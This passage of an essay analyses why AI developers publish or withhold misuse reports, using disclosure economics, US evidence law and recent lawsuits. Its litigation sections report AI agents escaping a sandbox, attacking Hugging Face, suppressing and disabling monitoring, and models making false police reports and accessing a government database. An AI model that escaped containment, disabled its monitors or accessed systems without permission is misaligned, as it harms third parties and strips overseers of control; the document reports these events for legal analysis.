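Suppose, purely for illustration, that the loss from disclosing is $10 million, the information given away is worth $2 million, the reputational gain is $4 million, and the loss if exposed after silence is $40 million. Publishing then costs 10 + 2 − 4 = $8 million, so the threshold is an 8/40, or 20%, chance of exposure. The developer should publish if it thinks the misuse has a 30% chance of surfacing, but stay silent if it thinks the chance is 10%.

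| Change to the illustrative numbers | Threshold for p |
|---|---|
| No change | 20% |
| Loss from disclosing halves to 5 | 7.5% |
| Reputational gain falls to 0 | 30% |
| Loss if exposed after silence halves to 20 | 40% |

Halving the loss from disclosing cuts the threshold by more than half, because the reputational gain then offsets most of the remaining loss. If the gain exceeded 12, the developer would publish even a case that could never otherwise become public.

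The rule implies that a developer may publish one case and withhold another that it discovered in the same week. Influence operations leave public traces, so researchers may find them and ask which model wrote the posts. A scammer who used a chatbot to translate private messages leaves much less for outsiders to find. If developers follow the rule, their reports will overrepresent the kinds of cases that outsiders could have discovered. OpenAI's February 2026 report fits this prediction, since four of its seven cases were influence operations. But OpenAI may simply find it easier to investigate operations whose output it can search for online.

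The rule also assumes that silence hurts a developer only if the misuse surfaces. That's reasonable for a single case that nobody outside the company has heard of, but less so if the company has never published anything, because its general silence may already look suspicious.

The formula implies that raising the loss from exposure after silence always encourages disclosure, but the quantities in it also affect each other. In *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) found that a seller of an asset may disclose less often when damages for withholding information rise, or when the seller becomes more likely to be caught. A plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing. This effect may be weak for AI misuse, because the victims often aren't the developer's customers and so don't pay for its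 product, but it's still a reason to be careful about assuming that harsher penalties for silence will produce more reports.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI company that can warn the public that its own tests have found a dangerous capability. The warning lets outsiders prepare, but a rival may infer from it that the company has made progress and speed up its own research. A company with a valuable lead loses more when the rival speeds up, so it withholds warnings more often.

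Paying companies to issue warnings doesn't stop a rival from speeding up in response. Over much of the range that Ding considers, a larger payment produces more warnings and makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. Adding a confidential channel with a narrower audience can make the rival less likely to respond to each public warning.

Ding's model concerns warnings about capabilities. Misuse reports probably give rivals less to react to, since they mostly involve models already on sale that any rival can test. Developers would probably most want to protect information about how they detect misuse.

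*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, warns that companies that disclose such risks gain little reputational credit and may even attract criticism, because disclosure isn't yet normal. The study covers AI risks in general, but the same may be true of misuse. If so, the first developers to disclose misuse suffer the most reputational harm. Later ones suffer less because readers already know that misuse happens at other companies, and companies that still disclose nothing start to look odd.

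### Why a developer might prefer not to look

Everything so far assumes that the developer knows about the misuse. A developer that expected trouble from knowing could try not to find out.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyze this problem for companies that can pay to study the risks of their products. If disclosure is voluntary, a company that studies its product can publish good results and hide bad ones. Customers may suspect a company that doesn't study its product of hiding bad results too. Both effects encourage research. But if companies must disclose whatever they learn, they can't hide bad results, and customers know that a silent company isn't hiding any. Companies then have less to gain from research, so they do less of it.

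In the ratings example, let q be 0.5 again. Under voluntary disclosure, a developer without evidence gets the silent rating of 41.4. A developer with evidence gets its true rating if that is above 41.4, and 41.4 otherwise, which averages about 58.6. Holding evidence is therefore worth about 17 points on average. If a law instead forces developers to publish all their evidence, those with evidence average 50, and those without it also get 50, because outsiders know they aren't hiding anything. Evidence is then worth nothing on average, so a selfish developer wouldn't pay to collect it.

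This version exaggerates the problem. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, evidence keeps some value under mandatory disclosure because companies can use it to set better prices. They conclude that either rule can be better for society, depending on whether the benefit of the extra research under voluntary disclosure outweighs the harm from the bad results that companies withhold.

The result also depends on the liability rule. It stays the same if companies pay for harm only when they took too little care. If companies pay for all the harm their products cause, customers expect compensation and don't need to worry about the risk, so a duty to disclose makes no difference in the basic model. These results rely on customers being able to avoid a risky product. When a scammer uses a chatbot against a credit union's members, the members aren't choosing whether to buy the chatbot, so their suspicions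 don't directly reduce the developer's sales. The developer may so feel less pressure to disclose than a manufacturer whose product harms its own buyers.

Developers also have a reason not to look for misuse because written records of what they find could be used against them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes legal guidance warning that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a design problem may later implicate the company. It argues that companies will tend to suppress documentation of dangers unless they are required to keep records. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), concern about liability leads companies to bury forensic findings after cyberattacks, and the same will probably happen with AI. Both arguments are plausible, but neither paper measures how much monitoring AI developers avoid.

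Less information isn't always a loss to society, because some information only helps one party get a better price. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure can make sellers spend too much on gathering information, and that sellers should have to disclose what they know. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that this conclusion can fail when owners know more than buyers even before investigating, as they often do. Information about misuse is usually worth having in any case, because a developer that discovers a scammer can close the account and warn the victims. If fear of disclosure reduced monitoring, the victims would lose that protection and the public would lose a report.

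A developer that hosts its model still has good reasons to monitor it. Misuse can lead to scandals and angry customers whether or not the developer knew about it. A court might also treat a failure to monitor as carelessness. Polinsky and Shavell note that if governments could perfectly control how much companies investigate, they should also require disclosure. In practice, regulators know too little to control this well.

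Few large developers therefore seem likely to stop monitoring altogether. A more realistic danger is that they would investigate less deeply. Software could ban an account for writing scam messages without anyone at the company asking who was behind it, how many people lost money, or which safeguard had failed. The developer would still be stopping misuse but would know very little that it could disclose.

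### How self-reporting can preserve deterrence

One way to make it less risky for a company to know about its own violations is to reduce the penalty when it reports them. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that this need not encourage violations.

For example, a law might require developers to maintain certain safeguards against misuse. If the regulator catches 20% of violators and fines them 40, a violator expects to pay 8 on average. Now the regulator offers a fine of 8, or slightly less, to any violator that reports itself. A developer considering dropping a safeguard to save money still expects to pay about 8 whether or not it plans to report, so the offer doesn't make it more likely to break the law. But once it has broken the law, the offer gives it a reason to report itself.

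The regulator also saves effort. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 companies break the rules. To catch 20% of violators by random inspection, the regulator has to inspect 200 companies. If all 100 violators report themselves, it can inspect 180 of the other 900 and keep the same 20% chance of catching anyone who hides a violation. Companies that dislike risk benefit too, because they pay a known amount instead of risking a fine of 40. Kaplow and Shavell add that early reports can help limit the damage, as when a company reports a toxic spill. For AI misuse, limiting the damage may matter more than saving inspections.

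If the regulator waived the whole fine for self-reporting, a developer could drop its safeguards, wait for something to go wrong, and then report itself. But if the reduced fine is still too high, nobody will report. A single reduced fine also can't suit every developer, because their chances of being caught differ. If the full fine is 40, a developer that knows it has only a 5% chance of being caught expects to pay 2, so it won't volunteer to pay 8. Kaplow and Shavell therefore recommend larger reductions when the authorities have little evidence. They also warn that some violators won't report because they underestimate the penalty or don't realize they have broken the law.

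Lower fines for self-reporting are hard to apply to misuse. When a user commits fraud with a model, the developer may not have violated any rule, so a lower fine matters only if the developer was also at fault, for example because it ignored repeated warnings about the account. Much of the loss from disclosure may also come from departing customers, press coverage and victims' lawsuits, which a regulator can't offset by lowering a fine. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbors (legal rules that shield companies meeting certain conditions from some or all liability), arguing that companies may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress information about risks. A safe harbor that covered private lawsuits would reduce more of the loss than a lower fine would, but it could also leave victims without compensation.

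### Why a misuse report is also good news

Buyers agree that a box with more apples is better. A misuse report is harder to classify as good or bad news, because it shows that criminals used the model but also that the developer caught them.

Disclosing misuse reveals both that it happened and that the developer caught it. Which matters more to a reader depends on what they believed beforehand. A legislator who assumed that criminals weren't using a chatbot will probably think worse of it after reading that 200 accounts used it for scams. A bank's security chief who assumed that criminals use every popular chatbot learns mainly that this developer can catch some of them.

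Suppose, again with invented figures, that the security chief thinks half of all developers are vigilant and half are careless. She expects a vigilant developer to publish a serious case in 80% of years and a careless one to do so in 20%. After reading a serious case, she should raise the probability that its developer is vigilant from 50% to 80%. But if she thought careless developers published just as often, because they attracted more criminals, she would learn nothing about vigilance from the report. This is why the same report could help a developer with one reader and hurt it with another.

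This mixture also makes unraveling harder to start. The seller with a full box of apples has the best news and can easily prove it, but a developer with almost no misuse has no cases to show. It could say that it looked and found nothing, but so could a developer that barely looked. Outsiders can't tell whether a silent developer is unusually safe or unusually negligent, so they have little reason to assume the worst.

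Developers could make silence more informative by publishing something that outsiders can check. For example, independent testers could measure what share of simulated misuse each developer catches. A developer that caught 90% would want to publish its score, and then one that caught 70% would want to publish too, to show that it wasn't among the worst. The argument about apples would then start to apply.

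Existing misuse reports are hard to check. Readers can look up a fake news site that a developer names, but they can't see what its operators typed into the model or how often the model refused to help. A selfish developer would therefore choose cases that made its detection look good and the harm look small. It would favor operations it had caught early, especially those run by foreign governments and with no identifiable victims.

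Some published cases fit that description, such as the two Chinese campaigns that drew almost no attention, but others don't. The Mali surveillance case, for example, is hard to see as an advertisement for Anthropic's detection, because banning the user didn't affect the platform. Anthropic may have thought a reputation for candor was worth the embarrassment, or it may have wanted to warn people even if doing so hurt the company.

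## Can a published report be used against the developer in court?

In the United States, plaintiffs and regulators can use a company's own report against it. Publishing a truthful account of misuse isn't unlawful in itself, but a lawyer can offer it as evidence of, for example, what the developer knew or whether its safety promises were honest. So far, lawyers have done this mainly with accounts of model incidents, not misuse. No court seems to have decided how to treat a misuse report, but the ordinary rules of negligence and evidence give a fair idea of what would happen.

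Suppose the developer in the credit union example publishes a report in March about the eleven accounts it banned for writing fraud-desk scripts. In June, a different scammer uses the same model to write a similar script and takes $40,000 from a member of another credit union. She sues the developer for negligence.

### Proof that the harm was foreseeable

The fraud victim has to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her loss. Foreseeability, meaning whether the developer could reasonably have expected the harm, affects all three. The March report helps her because it shows that the developer knew about this kind of fraud three months before she lost her money.

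Evidence of earlier incidents matters most when a criminal directly caused the harm. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), a woman sued a shopping center for not hiring security guards after an attacker raped her in the shop where she worked. The California Supreme Court ruled against her because she had no evidence of similar earlier crimes on the property. It held that a landlord has to hire guards only if violent crime is highly foreseeable, and that plaintiffs can rarely show this without such evidence. A developer that publishes its past misuse cases gives a plaintiff some evidence of this kind.

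The earlier cases have to resemble the new one. A report about fraud-desk scripts would help the credit union member a lot, a report about romance scams would help her less, and a report about surveillance in Mali wouldn't help her at all. The details that make a report useful to her lawyer also help banks recognize the scam, but a developer worried about lawsuits has a reason to keep them vague.

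But the developer knew about the scam in March whether or not it published a report, and once the victim sued, her lawyer could demand its internal records. Publication matters more before the lawsuit begins. Most scam victims never learn whether the scammer used a model to write the script, or which one. A detailed report might lead her to the developer and give her enough facts to stop a judge from dismissing her case early.

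California has used OpenAI's public warnings to argue that a model incident was foreseeable. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and points out that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A misuse report would be stronger evidence than such a warning, at least in a case about similar misuse, because it describes something that has already happened with the developer's own product.

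### The developer's own words

Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true, because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made it. However, Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) lets a party use its opponent's own statements, including statements by the opponent's employees about matters within their jobs. California has a similar rule for its state courts. A misuse report on a company's website would almost certainly qualify as the company's own statement.

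Courts can admit a developer's statement against it even if the developer was unsure of it or had no firsthand knowledge. For example, if a victim of the Cambodian dating scam sued, her lawyer could read the jury OpenAI's rough estimate of the number of victims. OpenAI could explain why the estimate was weak, but it probably couldn't keep it out merely because it was a guess. OpenAI could also explain its mistaken currency conversion, but it probably couldn't keep that out merely because it was wrong.

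Only the plaintiff can use this rule. If the developer offers its own report to prove that its monitoring works well, the report is hearsay, and the developer's investigators would have to testify and face cross-examination. If the plaintiff reads out only the embarrassing sentences, Rule 106 lets the developer introduce other parts that the jury ought in fairness to consider at the same time.

A report counts as a statement only by the company that wrote it, so if OpenAI describes a scam, a victim of the same scam on xAI's Grok generally can't use OpenAI's report to prove that the scam happened. But she can use it as evidence that xAI had warning of the danger, if she can show that people at xAI saw the report or should have. In this way, one company's report can increase the legal risk for companies that don't publish.

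Plaintiffs already quote OpenAI's explanations of its mistakes. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering, and publicly explained what had gone wrong. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o harmed a man by keeping him engaged while his mental state got worse. Quoting OpenAI's explanation, his lawyers write that the company "later admitted" that the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". This case concerns a model's behavior toward its own user, not misuse, but lawyers could quote a misuse report in the same way, including Anthropic's account of how Claude gave in to the police academy student.

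### How far the rule on later repairs goes

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 offers companies some protection. If someone is injured and a measure is then taken that would have made the injury less likely, the plaintiff can't use that measure to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. Without this rule, a company might delay fixing a dangerous product for fear that a jury would treat the fix as an admission of fault. A court can still admit evidence of the fix for other purposes, such as proving that it was feasible if the company disputes that.

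If the credit union member loses her money in June and the developer adds a new classifier in July, Rule 407 stops her from using the new classifier to argue that the developer was careless in June.

Rule 407 doesn't help the developer with the March report, however, because it covers only measures that a company takes after the injury in the case. The developer banned the eleven accounts and improved its detection three months before the plaintiff lost her money, so she can use both measures to show what it knew. The rule therefore doesn't protect the developer from what is probably the most dangerous use of a misuse report, showing that a later crime was foreseeable.

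Even when a report comes after the injury, the rule may protect only part of it. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), the federal appeals court in Boston held that the rule covers remedial measures but not an analysis of what went wrong, even though such analyses often lead to repairs. Several other federal appeals courts take a similar view. But in *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), the federal appeals court in San Francisco treated a police department's internal investigation of a man's death as a remedial measure. The court read the rule more narrowly in *In re Aircrash in Bali* (1989).

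A judge who follows the majority may exclude a sentence such as "we now scan for scripts that mention fraud desks" but can admit one such as "our classifier missed these scripts because it checked each message separately". This gives a developer a legal reason to publish its improvements without explaining what had failed. That may be why OpenAI didn't explain how its models came to produce the fake bar association card, though it may also have wanted to avoid teaching scammers how to escape detection.

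Federal rules also don't govern trials in state courts, where plaintiffs have filed most of the cases described here. California's rule on later repairs resembles the federal one, but the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took care. In such a case, a plaintiff might be able to use both the analysis and the repair.

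A company that keeps its analysis private may be able to rely on other protections. Courts often let a company withhold confidential legal advice and documents it prepared because it expected a lawsuit. Publishing an analysis gives up that protection for the published text, and an opponent may argue that it also gives up protection for related documents.

### When a report contradicts a promise

Governments can also use a report under consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against statements or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. Under either standard, the government can compare what a company promised about safety with what it later admitted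 in a report.

Suppose the developer tells customers on its safety page that its safeguards "prevent criminals from using our model". The March report contradicts that claim, but it would support a claim that the developer "looks for criminals and bans those it finds". The risk comes from what the developer promises, so it can reduce that risk by making more modest promises without publishing less, though its sales staff may want to make stronger ones.

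Eight states sued OpenAI on this theory on October 14, 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. Most of the alleged harms involve what ChatGPT told its users, including children. But the states also discuss agents that commit computer crimes, citing OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face incident. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

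The person who approves a company's disclosures may also face personal legal risk. In a lawsuit filed in June, the Florida Attorney General named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant and alleged that he had personally directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies.

A company's published safety policy can also become a promise. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company says the extra safeguards were required only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model couldn't do.

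Misuse reports often contain small claims or commitments, such as that the developer has built new detection for a scam or will share what it finds with banks. American courts sometimes hold that someone who takes on a protective task has to perform it with reasonable care, particularly if others rely on it. If a bank stopped looking for a scam because the developer had promised to warn it, and the developer then forgot, the bank would have a better case against the developer than if it had promised nothing. That seems unlikely to happen often, since banks have their own reasons to look for fraud.

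### A lead for investigators

Publication can also help a government work out what to ask for. OpenAI published a blog post about the Hugging Face incident, although California's AI law didn't require it to report the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. In August 2026, the Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) ordered OpenAI to hand over documents and answer questions. The subpoena defined the incident partly as whatever that post described as it stood on August 6.

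Three of the subpoena's 16 requests quote or name the post, and six more use the term that Alabama defined by reference to it. For example, OpenAI mentioned cases in which models used publicly exposed credentials on other services, and Alabama copied the phrase and asked for everything about such cases. The state might not have known to ask about them otherwise. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* concluded that OpenAI's public account had become "the basis for the demand".

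That is largely right, but Alabama also relied on a technical report by Hugging Face and on reporting by Reuters. Six of the requests closely followed a letter that 15 state attorneys general had sent to OpenAI on August 3. The coalition complained that OpenAI had operated an experimental model without adequate safeguards or oversight, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. If OpenAI had published nothing, the states would still have had a victim with detailed records of the attack.

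The subpoena's more burdensome requests went beyond the incident. Alabama asked for the names of every employee who had raised a safety concern about any model testing, and for documents about every other unauthorized intrusion by an OpenAI model, with no time limit on either request. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls the incident a "data breach" in its full title, but The Next Web notes that the subpoena cites only a consumer-protection statute.

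A state could do the same after a misuse report. Since Anthropic publishes only a selection of its cases, an investigator would know there are others and would naturally ask for all of them, along with the names of the staff who reviewed each account and any warnings they had given. The developer would then have to search years of records and pay lawyers to review them, even if nobody accused it of breaking the law.

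### The developer's defenses

In a misuse case, the developer can argue that a criminal caused the harm. The credit union member lost her money because a scammer lied to her, and American law usually doesn't require anyone to protect strangers from criminals. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a defendant who didn't help create a danger normally has no duty to protect people from it, unless the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. The member wasn't the developer's customer, but she would probably reply that the scammer was, and that the developer helped create the danger by writing the script.

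This defense is weaker if the crime was foreseeable. Courts often hold that someone else's crime doesn't excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because it risked that crime. For example, a locksmith who gives a stranger the keys to someone's house can't avoid liability by blaming the burglar. The March report makes it harder for the developer to argue that nobody could have expected a scammer to use its model.

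Knowing in general that criminals use its product doesn't by itself make a company liable for aiding them. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in a terrorist attack sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding the Islamic State by letting it use their services. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because knowing that the group used their platforms didn't amount to knowingly giving substantial help with the attack. Similarly, a report about scammers the developer has banned doesn't show that it knowingly helped the next one. But this reasoning protects the developer only against claims that it aided the fraud. A victim could still sue for negligence, which doesn't require proof that the developer meant to help anyone.

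Developers can't count on Section 230, the federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users write. It's doubtful whether the law covers text that a developer's own model generates.

The developer can also argue that it took reasonable care, which doesn't require stopping every scammer. If it can show that it found eleven accounts, banned them within days, warned the credit union and tested a new classifier, a jury may well decide that this was enough. In that case, the facts in the report help the developer more than they hurt it. This defense would be much weaker if the developer published the report in March, changed nothing, and let the same script through in June.

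A developer that never looked for misuse could say that it didn't know about the scam. That may help it argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable, but the member's lawyer can ask why it didn't look, especially if competitors had published reports about similar scams. As more developers monitor their models, a court is more likely to see monitoring as part of reasonable care. A developer with a good record of responding to misuse may therefore be safer than one with no record, though no court has tested this for AI misuse.

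### What California's case rests on

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares). The lawsuit concerns a model incident, so OpenAI can't blame a criminal user. The state alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. The evaluator METR had reported the same number of agents in its August 2026 investigation.

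The state's evidence comes from several places, which matter differently for a developer deciding what to publish.

| Allegation against OpenAI | Where the state got it |
|---|---|
| Its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring | OpenAI's own report, October 2026 |
| Models become harder to supervise as they become more capable | OpenAI's own research, November 2026 |
| It misled the public about robust monitoring and secure test environments | OpenAI's safety promises, which the state compares with what happened |
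| It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it | OpenAI's own account |
| It lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | What OpenAI told the state's investigators |
| It publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents | Comparison of OpenAI's publications with what it told investigators |
| It refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about | Alleged withholding |
| It answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages | Alleged withholding |

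OpenAI's October and November publications helped an opponent. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta cited both. The state was already investigating OpenAI when it published them, and the state cited the October report within about six weeks.

The state bases its deception claim on OpenAI's promises. It argues that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary from Headwaters Wire, adds that the state accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. OpenAI could have avoided some of these allegations by promising less.

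According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. If OpenAI had disclosed all of them, the state could still have used the full number but couldn't have pointed to a gap. Disclosing none would have made the gap larger, though the state would have had fewer details to start from. Partial disclosure can therefore look like concealment once somebody learns the total. The two numbers may not be fully comparable, since OpenAI may have used a broader definition of an incident when it answered investigators.

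California alleges that OpenAI withheld information from the state as well as from the public. It complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with material anyone could already read, including blog posts that the state calls "self-serving", and with several dozen messages that OpenAI had partly blacked out. Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026) quotes Bonta's complaint that OpenAI told investigators about 80 incidents but "failed to provide the detailed information we requested". So California treats OpenAI's publications as evidence when they contain admissions, but doesn't accept them as a substitute for answering a subpoena.

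No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also cited OpenAI's detailed technical reports, its work with independent investigators and its new framework for identifying misaligned agents. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also reports this reply.

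OpenAI isn't alone, as Anthropic's reports of its own model incidents show. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) notes that METR and similar organizations have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. An industry's usual practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't a complete defense, because a court can find that the whole industry was careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for not carrying working radios, even though most tugs didn't have them.

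It's also hard to show that California chose OpenAI because of its openness. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The attack was large and had an identifiable victim, another company. OpenAI would probably have faced an investigation even if it had published nothing, although the state would have had less material for its complaint.

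The possible penalty is hard to estimate because it depends on how a court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total for both defendants would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts can count misleading communications instead. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge counted individual communications as violations. By that method, a safety promise OpenAI made to many people could cost it much more than the incidents. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and to change how it tests models, and either could cost more than the penalties.

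### The nonprofits' suit and the federal inquiry

Four nonprofits sued five developers in the same San Francisco court that November. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The plaintiffs, who include the consumer group Public Citizen, want a court order rather than damages. They argue that the companies know they can't control their models.

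Much of their evidence consists of the companies' own warnings. They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" and cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly. They also cite a Google DeepMind paper, statements by Elon Musk, and Mark Zuckerberg's acknowledgment of concerns about misuse related to hacking and biological risk. Another source is a statement in Anthropic's filing for its share sale that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

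These quotations show that the executives took the dangers seriously, but a general prediction about AI doesn't prove that a particular product is unsafe or that a company deceived anyone. The suit also concerns future harm much more than past misuse. In all the incidents at the start of the complaint, models acted on their own, for example by making a false report to the Philadelphia police and accessing an Australian government health database without authorization.

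The nonprofits sued Meta and xAI even though neither company appears to have published misuse reports. Silence about misuse didn't protect them, because their executives had discussed the risks in interviews and essays. The companies may argue early on that the nonprofits have no right to sue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organization can meet this test if it spent its own resources responding to the practice, but the nonprofits would still have to prove that they did.

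In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC had confirmed subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI. The subpoenas were part of an inquiry that began that summer into possible consumer-protection violations, and they reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models.

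The FTC's questions seem to follow that summer's model incidents. It is unclear whether they also cover misuse by users, though a broad request for documents about safeguards could easily include records of banned accounts. Under its general powers, the agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order that restricts the company for years and seek fines if the company breaks it. The inquiry doesn't show that the FTC is targeting companies for disclosing misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published many misuse reports, but they are also two of the largest developers, and both had serious model incidents.

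### Has anyone relied on a misuse report?

As of early December 2026, no American lawsuit or public investigation appears to rely mainly on a developer's misuse report, though a lawyer may have quoted one in a complaint. California, Alabama, the nonprofits and the FTC focus mainly on model incidents, and the eight states focus mainly on what ChatGPT told its own users.

Some lawsuits over misuse rely mainly on evidence of what OpenAI allegedly knew in private. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes one in which a woman accuses her former boyfriend of using GPT-4o to write false psychological reports about her and sending them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients. She says she reported him, and that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but left his account open. British Columbia has sued OpenAI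 over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. Both plaintiffs allege that OpenAI had a warning about one person and didn't do enough.

The stalking lawsuit also shows how a plaintiff can use evidence of monitoring that a company never published. The plaintiff's lawyers learned that OpenAI had an internal category for flagging conversations about mass-casualty weapons, and they argue that a company wouldn't need such a category unless the problem were widespread. That isn't a strong inference, since a careful company would look for weapons requests even if they were rare. If OpenAI had published how often it used the category, the argument might have been less persuasive.

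Victims would find it hard in practice to sue over a misuse report. Many of the reported operations targeted people outside the United States or spread propaganda that caused no measurable financial loss. Developers also tend to leave out victims' names. This protects victims' privacy, but it also protects the developer, because people such as those whose card details the ShinyHunters affiliates stole may never learn that they have a reason to sue.

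The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence that misuse reports are legally safe, because companies have published them only since February 2024 and injured people often have two years or more to sue. A case would be easier to bring if an American victim could prove a financial loss and trace it to an account that the developer had already flagged. Her lawyer would most want the developer's internal records of that account, and she might learn that they exist from a misuse report.

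## What happens when misuse comes out some other way?

Publishing creates legal risk, but silence protects a developer only until somebody else reveals the misuse. The best-documented example involves the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

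Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

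OpenAI says the conversations didn't meet its "imminent and credible" threshold for contacting the police. It also says it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause. Those concerns are reasonable, since many people write violent fiction or voice dark thoughts and never hurt anyone. But a chatbot company sees only part of what a person is planning, so a standard that requires signs of an imminent attack will miss some attackers.

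Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed her. On February 10, 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public.

It's uncertain whether a call to the police in June would have prevented the attack. They had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. News of the conversations might have persuaded them to keep guns away from her, or it might have added little to what they knew.

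### How the case became public

OpenAI met with British Columbia officials the day after the shooting, in a meeting arranged before it happened. The province says that OpenAI didn't mention its concerns about the shooter's account and that it asked for a police contact a day later, according to the website Seek Your Sounds. OpenAI says it approached the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) on its own initiative. The public learned about the banned account from the Journal, whose reporters had spoken to people familiar with the internal debate. Mother Jones (2026) notes that OpenAI then confirmed the Journal's version of events.

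Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met OpenAI's leaders on February 24. He complained afterwards that they had brought no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). The Canadian news site The Logic reported that the federal government had threatened to legislate unless the company changed. The Office of Rep. Foushee published a letter to AI companies in which members of the US House of Representatives also cited the case.

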